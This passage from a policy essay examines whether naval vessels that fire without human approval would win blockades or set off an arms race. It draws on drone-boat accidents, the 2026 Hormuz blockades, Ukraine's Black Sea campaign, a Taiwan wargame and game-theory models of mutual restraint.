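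An extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, published as Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), explains the incident more fully. An operator on the dock had accidentally unlocked the drone boat's autonomous mode. Its software required it to stay 80 metres away from all objects, but it was still tied to the towboat. The drone swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized, then turned back and accelerated towards it. Another captain put his own boat between the drone and the man in the water. The incident lasted three minutes, and the man escaped serious injury.

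Keeping 80 metres away from everything is sensible in open water, but it was dangerous at the end of a tow rope, and the captain could not take control. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands.

In the second accident, in July, one drone boat ran into another that had stalled. Reuters cited a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. One problem was that the boats' own systems communicated poorly with the autonomy software supplied by other companies. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one supplier, L3Harris.

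Two accidents are little evidence of how often such boats fail. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the July crash appeared to be the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels. Crewed ships also collide, as the *Truman* did with a merchant ship off Egypt that February. But Manson writes that in 2025 the Pentagon's drone programme was not yet ready to put live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The Corsairs that hit Bandar Abbas about a year later carried explosives, but attacking a fixed target takes much less judgement than patrolling among neutral ships.

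### Why the rule invites decoys

If a vessel attacks only recognised enemies, a decoy has to resemble an enemy warship, and it must become more realistic and more expensive as recognition software improves. Under unrestricted engagement, a decoy only has to show up on the vessel's sensors and not identify itself as a friend. Better software does not solve this problem, because the decoy does not need to imitate anything. If the vessel fires a $3 million missile at a $30,000 float, its owner loses 100 times as much as the enemy does.

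Decoys also cause trouble for a navy that keeps human approval, because each one takes up an operator's time. But an operator who is unsure can hold fire while waiting or asking for another look.

The unrestricted side could tell its vessels to ignore small objects, or ships that broadcast a civilian identity. Each exception brings back some identification and gives enemy ships a new way to hide. Faking a friendly signal would help an enemy ship even more, because with no other check on identity, it might safely pass every uncrewed vessel in the area.

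False broadcasts like the *Khat Shekan*'s cost almost nothing to make and could also draw a vessel off its station to investigate, though one with working radar should not fire at empty water.

An enemy could also use a real neutral ship to trick an unrestricted vessel into the kind of incident that Gallego feared. This would take no hacking and very little deception, because a ferry from the right country would only have to sail within range.

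## Would unrestricted engagement win a blockade?

Unrestricted engagement would make it easier to close a strait to everyone, but harder to run a blockade. A blockading navy has to stop its enemy's trade while letting other ships pass, and a vessel that attacks everything it does not recognise cannot do that. The best recent evidence comes from the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran and the United States have both stopped ships for much of 2026, using very different methods.

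### How a blockade works

Neutral merchant ships can normally trade with a country at war if they carry no weapons or other military cargo. A blockade takes that freedom away, so it is lawful only under certain conditions.

The oldest condition is that the blockade must be effective. Governments used to announce blockades of whole coastlines with hardly a ship to enforce them. In 1856 the main European powers agreed in the Declaration of Paris that a blockade binds other countries only if the navy has enough force to keep ships away from the coast. Lawyers and naval experts collected the later rules in the San Remo Manual of 1994, which is not a treaty, though many navies use it as a guide. Its main conditions are these:

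- The blockading state must announce where the blockade applies, when it begins and how long it will last, and give neutral ships time to leave.
- It must treat ships of every country alike.
- It may not cut off the ports of neutral countries.
- It may not use a blockade just to starve civilians. If they run short of food, it must let relief supplies in, though it can inspect them.
- It may capture a merchant ship that it reasonably believes is breaking the blockade. It may attack the ship only if, after a warning, the ship clearly resists capture.

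A vessel under unrestricted engagement would break the rule about warnings almost every time it fired. It could broadcast a recorded message first, but it would then have to distinguish a resisting ship from one with a broken engine or a confused captain.

Most merchant ships turn back when a warship tells them to, and the cost of insurance stops many others from setting out. Owners pay for war-risk cover by the voyage, as a percentage of the ship's value. Before the 2026 crisis the rate for Hormuz was about 0.125%, or $125,000 for a ship worth $100 million. It rose to between 0.2% and 0.4% in the days before the war. By 9 March rates were reportedly four to six times what they had been a week earlier.

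If a $100 million ship has a one in 40 chance of being a total loss, the owner's expected loss is $2.5 million. Some owners will accept that if the pay is good enough. In October the price of hiring a supertanker from the Gulf to Asia reached a record of nearly $1.4 million a day, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A 20-day voyage at that rate would bring in $28 million, so the expected loss would exceed the income only if the chance of losing the ship were more than one in four. Crews may well refuse to sail at a much lower risk.

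### How Iran closed the strait

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within hours Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who patrol the strait, were warning ships by radio that none could pass. Attacks on tankers began the next day, and on 4 March Iran announced that the strait was closed. Its forces used missiles, aerial drones, explosive boats, gunboats and mines. Early tracking data showed traffic down by 70%, and tanker traffic then fell almost to nothing.

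Iran never formally declared a blockade, and it soon began making exceptions. By late March it was letting through some ships owned in China, India, Pakistan and other countries it considered friendly. It reportedly charged some ships up to $2 million to pass through the strait, and in May it set up an authority to control transits. The exceptions earned money and spared countries that Iran did not want as enemies. Iran could not have made them if it had used vessels that attacked every ship.

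### How the United States blockaded Iran

The American blockade began on 13 April, after peace talks failed. It covered ships going to or from Iranian ports, but not traffic to other Gulf ports. More than 10,000 people, over a dozen warships and dozens of aircraft took part on the first day. Six merchant ships turned back and none tried to get through. By 22 May, American forces had turned away 94 ships.

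The United States lifted the blockade on 18 June under an agreement to end the war. The agreement collapsed within weeks, and the blockade resumed on 14 July. Two days later only three commodity ships crossed the strait, according to MarineLink's *US-Iran Attacks Escalation Chokes Hormuz Shipping* (2026). Two had left by the Iranian route and then stopped in the Gulf of Oman, where American forces were waiting. IANS's *US Redirects 24 Vessels in Iran Blockade* (2026) reports that more than 20 warships and hundreds of aircraft were involved by the end of July.

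On 5 October Central Command announced that American forces had redirected 130 ships, disabled three and destroyed 13 in this second blockade, according to Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026). Nearly nine in ten of these ships turned back. The 13 destroyed merchant ships include vessels from what Central Command calls the Revolutionary Guards' shadow network, and it is unclear how many were running the blockade at the time. Israel National News' *US CENTCOM* (2026) puts the number redirected by 11 November at close to 150.

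At least 26 ships got past the American line in the first week of the blockade, according to Lloyd's List. But by August the governor of Iran's central bank said that oil exports had effectively stopped, and by September inflation had reached 70%.

Iran has not given in. In late November an adviser to its supreme leader said that Iran would neither reopen the strait nor allow the blockade to continue, according to Al-Monitor's *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026). Iran still sells some oil overland and across the Caspian Sea, and in November the United States set up a task force to target those routes as well.

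### How closed is the strait?

At the start of December, ships with their transponders on were crossing the Strait of Hormuz at 6% of the pre-war rate (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline*, 2026), or about eight a day. The average in August was 12 a day (MarineLink, *Hormuz Traffic Dwindles As US Threatens Economic Pressure*, 2026).

These counts miss ships with their transponders off, so they understate how much traffic still gets through the strait. In the week to 11 October, one tracking service counted an average of 0.6 tankers a day. At about the same time, the data company Kpler estimated that 8.5 million barrels of crude oil were leaving each day, enough to fill four supertankers. EconoTimes gives a more recent estimate of 10 to 12 million barrels a day for all oil, roughly half the prewar level of about 20 million.

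Sailing through the strait is frightening. *No Lights, No Radio* (Longley, 2026) describes a tanker captain who saw a blast ahead and had to veer his 300-metre ship around the vessel in front. Many tankers sail under naval escort or transfer their oil to other ships outside the strait.

EconoTimes cites a count of 33 strikes on merchant ships in November. If about 40 ships a day were crossing, including those with American help, that is about one strike for every 36 crossings. The risk of being hit on a crossing was probably lower, since the count may include ships hit elsewhere, and most ships that Iran hits do not sink. The risk still kept most ships away.

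More attacks seem to deter more ships, though the evidence here covers only a fortnight and proves little. In the week to 5 October there were nine attacks on tankers in the strait, the highest weekly total of the war, and Iran's forces were blamed for most of them. Kpler estimates that crude exports fell from 13.2 million barrels a day in late September to 8.5 million in early October.

Governments can counter this by making insurance cheaper. *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway were backing a $40 billion American facility to share the risk. In July London insurers were getting fewer enquiries about crossing the strait, and some said the price had risen, according to *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (gCaptain, 2026). *War Risk Claims Top $2 Billion as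 Shipping Attacks Spread Beyond Hormuz* (LaRocco, 2026) reports that claims had passed $2 billion by September and calls this the second-biggest payout for marine underwriters in more than a decade.

### Who approved the attacks?

In the American attacks with detailed public accounts, crewed ships and aircraft fired the weapons, usually after plenty of warning. On 19 April the destroyer *Spruance* warned the Iranian cargo ship *Touska* for six hours before firing into its engine room. Marines then boarded and seized the ship. On 26 November American aircraft stopped a cargo ship leaving Bandar Abbas by hitting its stern, without hurting the crew, according to Central Command.

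The blockade caused harm even with human approval of attacks. In June, India's shipping minister said that an American attack on a tanker in the Gulf of Oman had killed three Indians.

Much less is known about Iran's decisions. The Revolutionary Guards have named ships they say they struck for using unauthorised routes, which suggests that somebody chose the targets. There is no public evidence that Iran's explosive boats or drones attacked whatever they encountered.

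Iranian crews also attacked ships that their government had apparently meant to spare, and a policy of sparing some ships only works if the crews know about it. On 18 April gunboats fired on the Indian tanker *Sanmar Herald* after it had received clearance to pass. Four days later another gunboat hit the container ship *Epaminondas* with gunfire, although it also had permission.

### What would unrestricted vessels have added?

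The answer depends on which of three jobs a navy is trying to do.

| Job | What it requires | Would unrestricted engagement help? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a blockade | Stop ships using enemy ports and let the rest pass | Hardly, because it stops both |
| Break a blockade | Drive off the enemy's warships so that merchant ships can get in | Only in waters that merchant ships avoid |
| Close a waterway | Make it too dangerous for anyone to cross | Yes, especially at first |

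In early November, American forces were helping about 34 ships a day cross the strait and turning back roughly one every two days. If the United States had enforced its blockade with unrestricted vessels stationed there, over two days they would have stopped that one ship but also attacked about 68 that American forces were trying to help. Washington could exempt ships that had registered with its navy, but then the vessels would have to identify ships again.

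A blockade also involves inspection. In July, Marines boarded two tankers to check their compliance. No uncrewed boat can search a ship's hold, whatever its rules for firing, so some of the inspection work will need people for a long time.

Sinking ships on sight would deter their owners more than turning the ships back. A ship that turns back loses only time and fuel, so its owner may try again. Central Command said that the tanker *Lavine* had tried to break the blockade four times before American forces disabled it in July. The owner might never have sent the tanker if it would probably have been lost on the first attempt. But a navy that requires human approval to fire can also choose to disable a ship sooner.

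The case is much better for closing a strait. The boats are cheap and have no crew for the defenders to exhaust or frighten. Suppose closing the strait takes 50 attack boats on patrol, at $1.2 million each, the price of a Corsair. If each boat lasts ten days, the owner must replace five a day, at a cost of $6 million. That is far less than the value of the oil that normally passes through Hormuz each day. If each boat lasts only two days, the cost rises to $30 million a day and the owner needs 750 new boats a month, so the supply of boats would probably become a limit before money did.

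These boats are cheap mostly because they carry no crew. Remotely piloted boats would cost about the same, and their operators could still decide not to attack a ship. Unrestricted boats could keep working when their communications are jammed. They would also attack more unidentified ships, which may frighten off more shipping.

Unrestricted vessels would also close the strait to the country that deployed them. Until the American blockade, Iran was exporting its own oil through Hormuz, and such vessels would have threatened any Iranian tanker they failed to recognise. Foreign ships collecting Iranian oil would have been in even more danger. After July, Iran had less to lose, because the Americans had already stopped most of its exports. A blockaded country may therefore find total closure more tempting the longer the blockade lasts.

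Even then, some imports matter. Kpler figures published by MarineLink show only two ships passing through Hormuz on 14 August, one of them a grain ship entering Iranian waters. An Iranian fleet that attacked every ship might have sunk it. China, which got about a third of its oil through the strait before the war, would also have had much more reason to turn against Iran.

Neutral countries' anger can take a long time to have any effect, though. In March President Trump asked China and NATO to help reopen the strait, and both declined. Iran was already fighting the strongest navy in the world, so it had less to fear from provoking neutrals than Germany had in 1917. Losing neutral support does more harm to a country that still has powerful states to keep out of the war.

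### How Ukraine reopened its ports

In the Black Sea, a weaker navy recently broke a blockade. After Russia invaded in February 2022, its fleet cut off Ukraine's ports, and Ukraine had almost no large warships. That summer the United Nations and Turkey arranged a deal that let grain ships through after inspection. Russia withdrew from the deal in July 2023 and warned that it would treat ships heading for Ukraine as possible carriers of weapons.

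By then the Russian fleet had lost its flagship, the *Moskva*, which Ukrainian missiles sank in April 2022. In August 2023 a remotely piloted boat badly damaged a landing ship near Novorossiysk, on Russia's own coast. That month Ukraine opened a shipping route close to its shore and through Romanian and Bulgarian waters. Russia moved many of its warships away from Crimea, and by early 2024 Ukraine's seaborne exports were back near their pre-war level.

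Missiles, air strikes and subsidised insurance also helped, but the boats show that a country can push back a stronger fleet while operators choose the targets.

Requiring human approval for attacks probably helped Ukraine. Most of the ships carrying its grain were foreign, and boats under unrestricted engagement could have attacked the trade Ukraine was trying to restore. Ukraine might have confined such boats to the waters around Russia's naval bases, where few neutral ships had reason to go. That would have reduced the danger, though a boat that drifted or lost its bearings could still have ended up in the shipping route.

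Ukraine has had a harder time using the same boats against Russian trade. In November 2025 the boats hit two empty tankers, the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, off the Turkish coast. Ukraine had chosen both ships because they belonged to the fleet that carries Russian oil in defiance of sanctions. Turkey still objected to attacks so close to its shores, and would presumably have objected much more if the boats had attacked any ship they met.

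### A wargame around Taiwan

Taiwan is more exposed to a blockade than Ukraine because it is an island that imports nearly all its energy. For a 2025 study, CSIS ran 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade. Energy was Taiwan's weak point, particularly natural gas. The island stores less than two weeks' worth of gas. Convoys could bring in supplies, but often with heavy losses of ships and aircraft.

*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026) describes a smaller game that dealt directly with uncrewed vessels. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, ran it over two days in November 2025. One team played the United States, another played China, and a third umpired. The players included former military and intelligence officials, scholars and people from industry. The American team had a supply of small, expendable, long-range underwater drones controlled by AI, of a kind that companies are still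 developing.

The game had three turns:

1. China imposed a quarantine, a more limited restriction on shipping that it presented as law enforcement. Ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan had to go to the Chinese mainland for inspection first. The American drones kept watch, but their information did not change China's plans.
2. A Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coastguard ship. Soon afterwards a torpedo or an underwater drone apparently sank the frigate. China assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases in Taiwan.
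3. The two sides fought for access to the island. In the shallow, narrow Taiwan Strait, China destroyed the drones faster than new ones could arrive. In the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, swarms of drones sank Chinese ships as they tried to pass. The game ended with the war still escalating.

Garlauskas and the other participants concluded that such drones would be useful but not decisive. The drones would need large numbers, early planning and support from other forces.

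This was a single game, and its results depended on the umpires' assumptions about drones that nobody has used in combat. The leader of the American team later thought the umpires might have underrated the drones, because a large group could act as a mobile minefield in waters too dangerous for crewed ships. Albacore, which develops underwater vehicles, helped pay for the project and would presumably have welcomed a more enthusiastic verdict, so the modest one is fairly credible.

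The game did not cover how attacks would be authorised. But the drones had to stay submerged and mostly out of contact, so they relied heavily on programmed actions. In effect, the American side had much of the freedom that supporters of autonomous weapons want, but it still could not hold the Taiwan Strait. The strait's depth and the width of its entrances mattered more than that freedom.

Unrestricted engagement also conflicts with China's opening move, because a government that claims to be carrying out customs inspections cannot sink every ship that approaches. If it wants to increase the pressure gradually, or stop short of war, it needs forces that can inspect one ship and let the next one pass.

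### Short wars and long ones

An unrestricted fleet would have its best chance of surprising the enemy in the first days of a war, before the enemy had organised convoys or learned to find its boats. It would also do the most harm to neutrals then, because they would not have had time to leave. On 21 April, more than seven weeks after fighting began at Hormuz, about 2,000 ships and 20,000 seafarers were still stuck in the Gulf.

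But blockades rarely work within days. The first American blockade of Iran lasted 66 days and ended with an agreement. The blockade may have helped to bring that about, but Iran had also been through weeks of bombing. The second had lasted 144 days by 5 December without leading to another agreement. Iran had oil already at sea to sell, and it could trade across several land borders.

Over months, the other side adapts. By mid-October, Middle Eastern oil exports by all routes were averaging more than 24 million barrels a day, according to Kpler, slightly above their level before the war. Pipelines, escorts and transfers between ships had made up for much of the oil no longer passing normally through Hormuz, although transport cost far more. An unrestricted fleet would face the same kind of adaptation and have to keep replacing its boats while its own side went on losing trade.

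An unrestricted fleet would do best against an isolated country with small stocks and no land border. Taiwan fits that description, and a week or two without gas deliveries could cause a crisis. But the Taiwan Strait is a major route to China's own ports, so a Chinese fleet that attacked everything there would also blockade part of China. In *Aquatic Tiger*, China controlled the strait without needing to attack everything in it.

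## Would rivals be forced to copy it?

If one navy let its ships fire without human approval, a rival would not necessarily have to do the same. Copying makes sense only if it would harm the rival less than continuing to require approval. The harms of copying include attacks on the wrong ships and the added danger when two fleets both fire without approval. People who disagree about whether an arms race is coming mostly disagree about how large those harms are.

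Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what someone else chooses, can show how large they would have to be. The scores below are invented, but they make it easier to see which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

### The basic game

Two rival navies, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval or drop it, without knowing what the other will do. If both keep it, each scores 3. If only one drops it, that navy can fire sooner and keep fighting when jammed, so it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both drop it, neither has an edge and both have less control over their own fleets, so each scores 2. The table lists A's score first.

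| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops approval** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A gets 2 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

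*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes a very similar case. A defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment while a rival makes the same choice. The minister's country gains a decisive edge if it alone deploys rapidly, but both countries end up worse off if both do.

In the table, A scores higher if B keeps human approval, whatever A does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might therefore insist on human control of their adversaries' weapons. But B will expect the same restraint in return, and A would rather not give it.

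### Adding the cost of mistakes

So far, dropping approval has carried no penalty unless both sides do it. In practice, a navy that drops approval may hit the wrong targets, turn neutral countries against it and sink some of its own ships. If we subtract a penalty, *c*, for these harms from the score of any navy that drops approval, a navy scores 4 − *c* if it drops approval alone and 2 − *c* if both sides do.

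If *c* is below 1, the prisoner's dilemma remains. If *c* is 0.5, for example, a side that drops approval scores 3.5 instead of 3 against a rival that keeps it, and 1.5 instead of 0 against a rival that drops it.

If *c* is between 1 and 2, each navy wants to do whatever the other does. For example, when *c* is 1.5, a navy whose rival keeps human approval scores 3 by keeping it too and 2.5 by dropping it. If the rival drops approval, the navy scores 0.5 by dropping it too and 0 by keeping it. This is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a passing hare.

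In a stag hunt, a navy keeps human approval if it thinks its rival is likely enough to keep it too. With these scores, that probability must be at least 2 − *c*. If *c* is 1.9, a 10% chance is enough. If *c* is 1.1, the navy has to be 90% sure, and few navies are that sure of what an enemy will do.

If *c* is above 2, keeping approval is best whatever the rival does, and no agreement is necessary.

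*c* depends on the waters and on what the navy gives up. In the earlier example of a busy strait, 98% of attacks under unrestricted engagement hit the wrong ships, so *c* would probably be well above 2. For a vessel that attacks only identified warships in empty ocean, *c* could be close to zero. A navy facing an unrestricted fleet might therefore have good reason to drop human approval but no reason to stop identifying its targets.

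### When both sides drop approval

Two fleets that both fire without approval might start a battle by accident, or keep fighting after their governments want to stop. If *d* is the additional loss to each side from this risk, each navy scores 2 − *c* − *d* when both drop approval.

Suppose *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 2:

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
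| **A drops approval** | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A still wants to drop approval if B keeps it. But if B drops approval, A does better by keeping it, because 0 is better than −0.5. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both crash. Each navy would like to be the only one to drop approval, and the worst result is for both to drop it.

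The two costs together determine which game the navies are playing:

| | *c* + *d* below 2 | *c* + *d* above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ***c* below 1** | Prisoner's dilemma: both drop approval | Chicken: one drops it and the other keeps it |
| ***c* above 1** | Stag hunt: both keep it or both drop it | Both keep it |

Only in the top left-hand corner does competition push both navies to drop approval regardless of what they expect from each other.

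### What if one side has already moved?

Suppose A has dropped approval and will not restore it. B scores 0 if it keeps approval and 2 − *c* − *d* if it doesn't, so B should follow only if *c* + *d* is below 2. A government that says "they have done it, so we must" is assuming that *c* + *d* is below 2.

Even if B is right not to follow, its score has fallen from 3, when both navies kept approval, to 0. It has good reason to respond, but copying is only one way to do so. Britain answered Germany's submarines in 1917 with convoys. Copying the German rule would have achieved little, since the British blockade had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans. The Belfer Center study suggests that China might respond to American autonomous weapons with its own, with weapons designed to destroy them, or with more ordinary military hardware.

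Dropping approval may also hurt one side more than the other. Suppose *d* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5 for A but 1.5 for B, perhaps because B depends more on neutral countries. A then does best by dropping approval and B by keeping it, whatever the other does. A scores 3.5 and B scores 0. A government that cares little about sinking neutral ships can therefore gain an advantage over a more careful one, at least until neutral governments respond.

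### A middle option

Navies could also choose limited delegation, a middle option between keeping and dropping human approval. A vessel needs human approval to fire whenever its radio link works. If the link fails, it may attack only warships it has identified as the enemy's, within an area and period its commander set beforehand.

This would give B back much of what it loses by standing alone, because jamming would no longer silence its vessels. Suppose that B scores 1.5 with limited delegation against a navy that has dropped approval completely. B should then copy A in full only if 2 − *c* − *d* is more than 1.5, so *c* + *d* must be below 0.5. When B's only alternative was to do nothing, the limit was 2. *c* + *d* could easily fall between these limits, in which case B should copy A if it would otherwise do nothing, but not if it can use limited delegation.

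Limited delegation also makes dropping approval less attractive. A scored 4 partly because B's vessels stopped fighting when jammed. If they keep fighting, A might score only 2.5 before subtracting costs, which is less than the 3 it gets when neither side drops approval completely. A would then have no reason to drop approval completely unless it expected B to do so.

These numbers are favourable to limited delegation because they assume that two navies using it do as well as two that require human approval for every attack. Limited delegation would still cause some mistakes. It might also be unstable, since a commander could enlarge the area a little at a time, and A could not easily tell whether B's vessels were following the narrow rule or a much looser one.

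### Can the two sides keep a bargain?

Rival navies usually meet more than once, so each can punish the other for breaking an understanding. Suppose A and B play the basic game repeatedly, with *c* and *d* at zero. Each keeps human approval until it catches the other cheating, then drops approval for good.

A navy that cheats scores 4 instead of 3 each round until its rival notices, and 2 instead of 3 in every round afterwards. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the navy's discount factor, the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. At a factor of 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

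If the rival notices the cheating at once, the cheating side gains one point in one round and loses one in every later round. Cheating then brings no net gain if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, the cheating side gains three points before the punishment begins, and the factor must be at least about 0.79 to rule out a net gain. If the rival takes ten rounds, the factor must be at least 0.93.

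The discount factor also reflects the chance that there won't be a next round. Suppose each round is a month, and both navies think there is a one in four chance each month of a war that ends the rivalry. Their discount factor can then be at most 0.75. That is high enough for restraint to last if cheating is obvious, but not if it takes three months to detect. Restraint is therefore most likely to fail in a severe crisis, when each side has the least reason to care about later rounds.

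Including losses from mistakes makes the bargain easier to keep. If cheating takes three rounds to notice, setting *c* to 0.5 lowers the required factor from 0.79 to 0.63.

### Why nobody can see the change

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, explain why detection could take a very long time. The difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be as small as a checkbox on an operator's screen, so counting or measuring the weapons would not distinguish them. They argue that no country would let a rival inspect its weapons' software, and that even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

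The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of agreements that might prevent accidents between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. According to the study, each side can see the position, markings and broadcasts of the other's vessels, and in some cases their weapons, but not whether a vessel is operating by itself or what rules determine when it will fire.

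A navy could provoke a rival's vessel to find out whether it fires without human approval. If the vessel shoots while its radio link is jammed, it probably did not wait for approval. But its orders may be different in wartime, so holding fire in peacetime proves very little.

A more general obstacle is that inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but a government will refuse if they would also learn how to defeat its weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about races to build superintelligent AI, discusses this problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified. For an autonomous vessel, the two kinds of information are nearly the same, because code that shows how it decides to fire also shows how it recognises a target, and an enemy could use that to fool it.

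Poor visibility also causes false accusations. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that one side mistakes an accident or a badly judged human decision for cheating. A bargain that ends permanently after one accusation would have only about a 54% chance of lasting a year. A more forgiving navy would keep the bargain going longer but give a real cheat more time before it was punished.

### The security dilemma

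This can happen even if neither side wants a war. It is an example of the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions alarm the other. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the prisoner's dilemma to work out when states are more likely to cooperate. They are more likely to do so when they lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when mutual restraint is valuable and mutual hostility is harmful, and when each expects the other to hold back. These conditions correspond to the numbers above. For instance, limited delegation raises the 0 that a restrained navy gets when its rival drops approval, and *c* and *d* make dropping approval less attractive.

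Jervis also thought that the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether the two can be told apart. It is mildest when defence has the advantage and is easy to recognise. A Phalanx gun comes close to this because it threatens nobody who stays a few kilometres away. Other navies have therefore had little reason to worry about its automatic mode.

At the other extreme, a missile-armed patrol vessel could guard its own harbour or close another country's, and its appearance does not reveal which it is meant to do. Missile warfare at sea also tends to favour the attacker. The security dilemma would therefore be severe even if every navy published its rules for opening fire, and it is worse because navies can keep those rules secret.

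Making a rival less safe can make sense because it may deter the rival from attacking, as Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, drawing on the work of the political scientist Charles Glaser. But the rival's reaction can leave both sides worse off. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and both sides ended up using it. Soldiers suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

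Robert Work raised the same worry in 2016. He asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make decisions faster, "even if they're bad." Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma. But bad decisions are part of *c*. If the machines are bad enough, the competitor has mostly harmed itself, and the United States would be foolish to copy it.

### Can a navy gain by giving up control?

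In the game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it happen. The other driver then knows they are the only one who can still swerve. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their position by visibly giving up the freedom to back down.

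A government might try this by announcing that its uncrewed vessels will attack any warship that crosses a line, and that nobody will be able to stop them. With *c* at 0.5 and *d* at 2, the threat should work if the rival believes it, because the rival's best reply is then to keep human approval and accept a score of 0.

It would be very hard to make the rival believe that the weapons would fire without human approval. The Belfer Center considers an American "tripwire" in which autonomous weapons would attack Chinese ships that entered Taiwan's territorial waters. It concludes that Washington would struggle to prove that its commanders had given the weapons those orders. If Beijing suspected a bluff, it could test the threat gradually, perhaps by first sending in a coastguard cutter. The weapons would then either fire and start a war over a cutter, or hold back and reveal that the threat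 was empty.

For the threat to work, the attacks must also stop when the rival gives in, since otherwise the rival has no reason to obey. A vessel under unrestricted engagement would fire at a warship that was turning back, and at any neutral ship nearby. Its owner could fit a radio command to call it off, but the rival would then know that the owner could still back down.

A declared minefield is a better commitment, because ships can stay safe by keeping out and everyone knows the mines can't take new orders. Autonomous vessels might work much the same way if they stayed inside a small, announced area, but they would then lose most of what distinguishes them from mines.

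A and B can also each commit themselves irrevocably before learning that the other has done so, in which case both score −0.5.

The Soviet Union built something like an automatic commitment to nuclear retaliation, a system called Perimeter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that, by most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and order a strike. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, and a secret system cannot deter an enemy, so it was probably meant more as insurance for Soviet leaders than as a threat.

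Rivals cannot see whether a warship's software requires human approval to fire, which weakens a navy's promise to keep that requirement as well as a threat to fire without it. A navy that does keep human approval has no easy way to prove it, so an anxious rival may drop its own requirement because it wrongly believes the navy has already done so.

### Is there an arms race?

Altmann and Sauer, who belong to a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons, think an arms race is likely. They argue that if one leading country fields autonomous weapons, others will very probably follow because doing so is easy. The weapons need no rare materials, much of the technology is commercial, and software is easy to copy or steal. They quote Work's admission that the United States might have to reconsider its restraint if it faced "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines".

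Copying would therefore be cheap, but a country also needs a reason to do it. Altmann and Sauer expect fleets of autonomous weapons to trigger each other and turn a crisis into a war, so they think *d* is large. If *d* is large enough, the game becomes chicken, and a country whose rival has already adopted them should not follow. Their forecast of a race therefore seems to hold only if leaders underestimate the danger, or ignore it because it will only matter in a crisis that may never come, though neither would be surprising.

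The Belfer Center is more favourable to autonomous weapons but also expects the United States and China to push each other into building more. It warns that China could gain the advantage because its industry can produce these weapons more quickly and cheaply.

Scharre objects to the term "arms race". The political scientist Michael Wallace defined one in 1979 as abnormally fast growth in two rivals' military spending, driven by their competition. He thought normal growth was 4 or 5% a year after inflation, while spending in an arms race grew by more than 10% and sometimes by 20 or 25%. Against that standard, Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at about 1% and described an "adoption competition" over who could put the technology to use.

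Those figures now look dated. In late 2025 the Pentagon closed Replicator and moved its work into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026 and that the administration requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. But this was only a request, and part of the increase is a change in bookkeeping. The Pentagon told Task & Purpose that the request combines spending on "all unmanned efforts", which would include many vehicles that people pilot remotely. Wallace's test also requires fast growth in both rivals' total military spending, which one American budget line cannot show.

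Spending is a poor measure of this competition because a navy could remove human approval from every vessel it owns with a software update, and its budget would hardly change. Scharre's preferred term, "security dilemma", fits better. Scharre still worries that countries could automate more and more of their forces to keep up with each other until people lose control of the pace of war.

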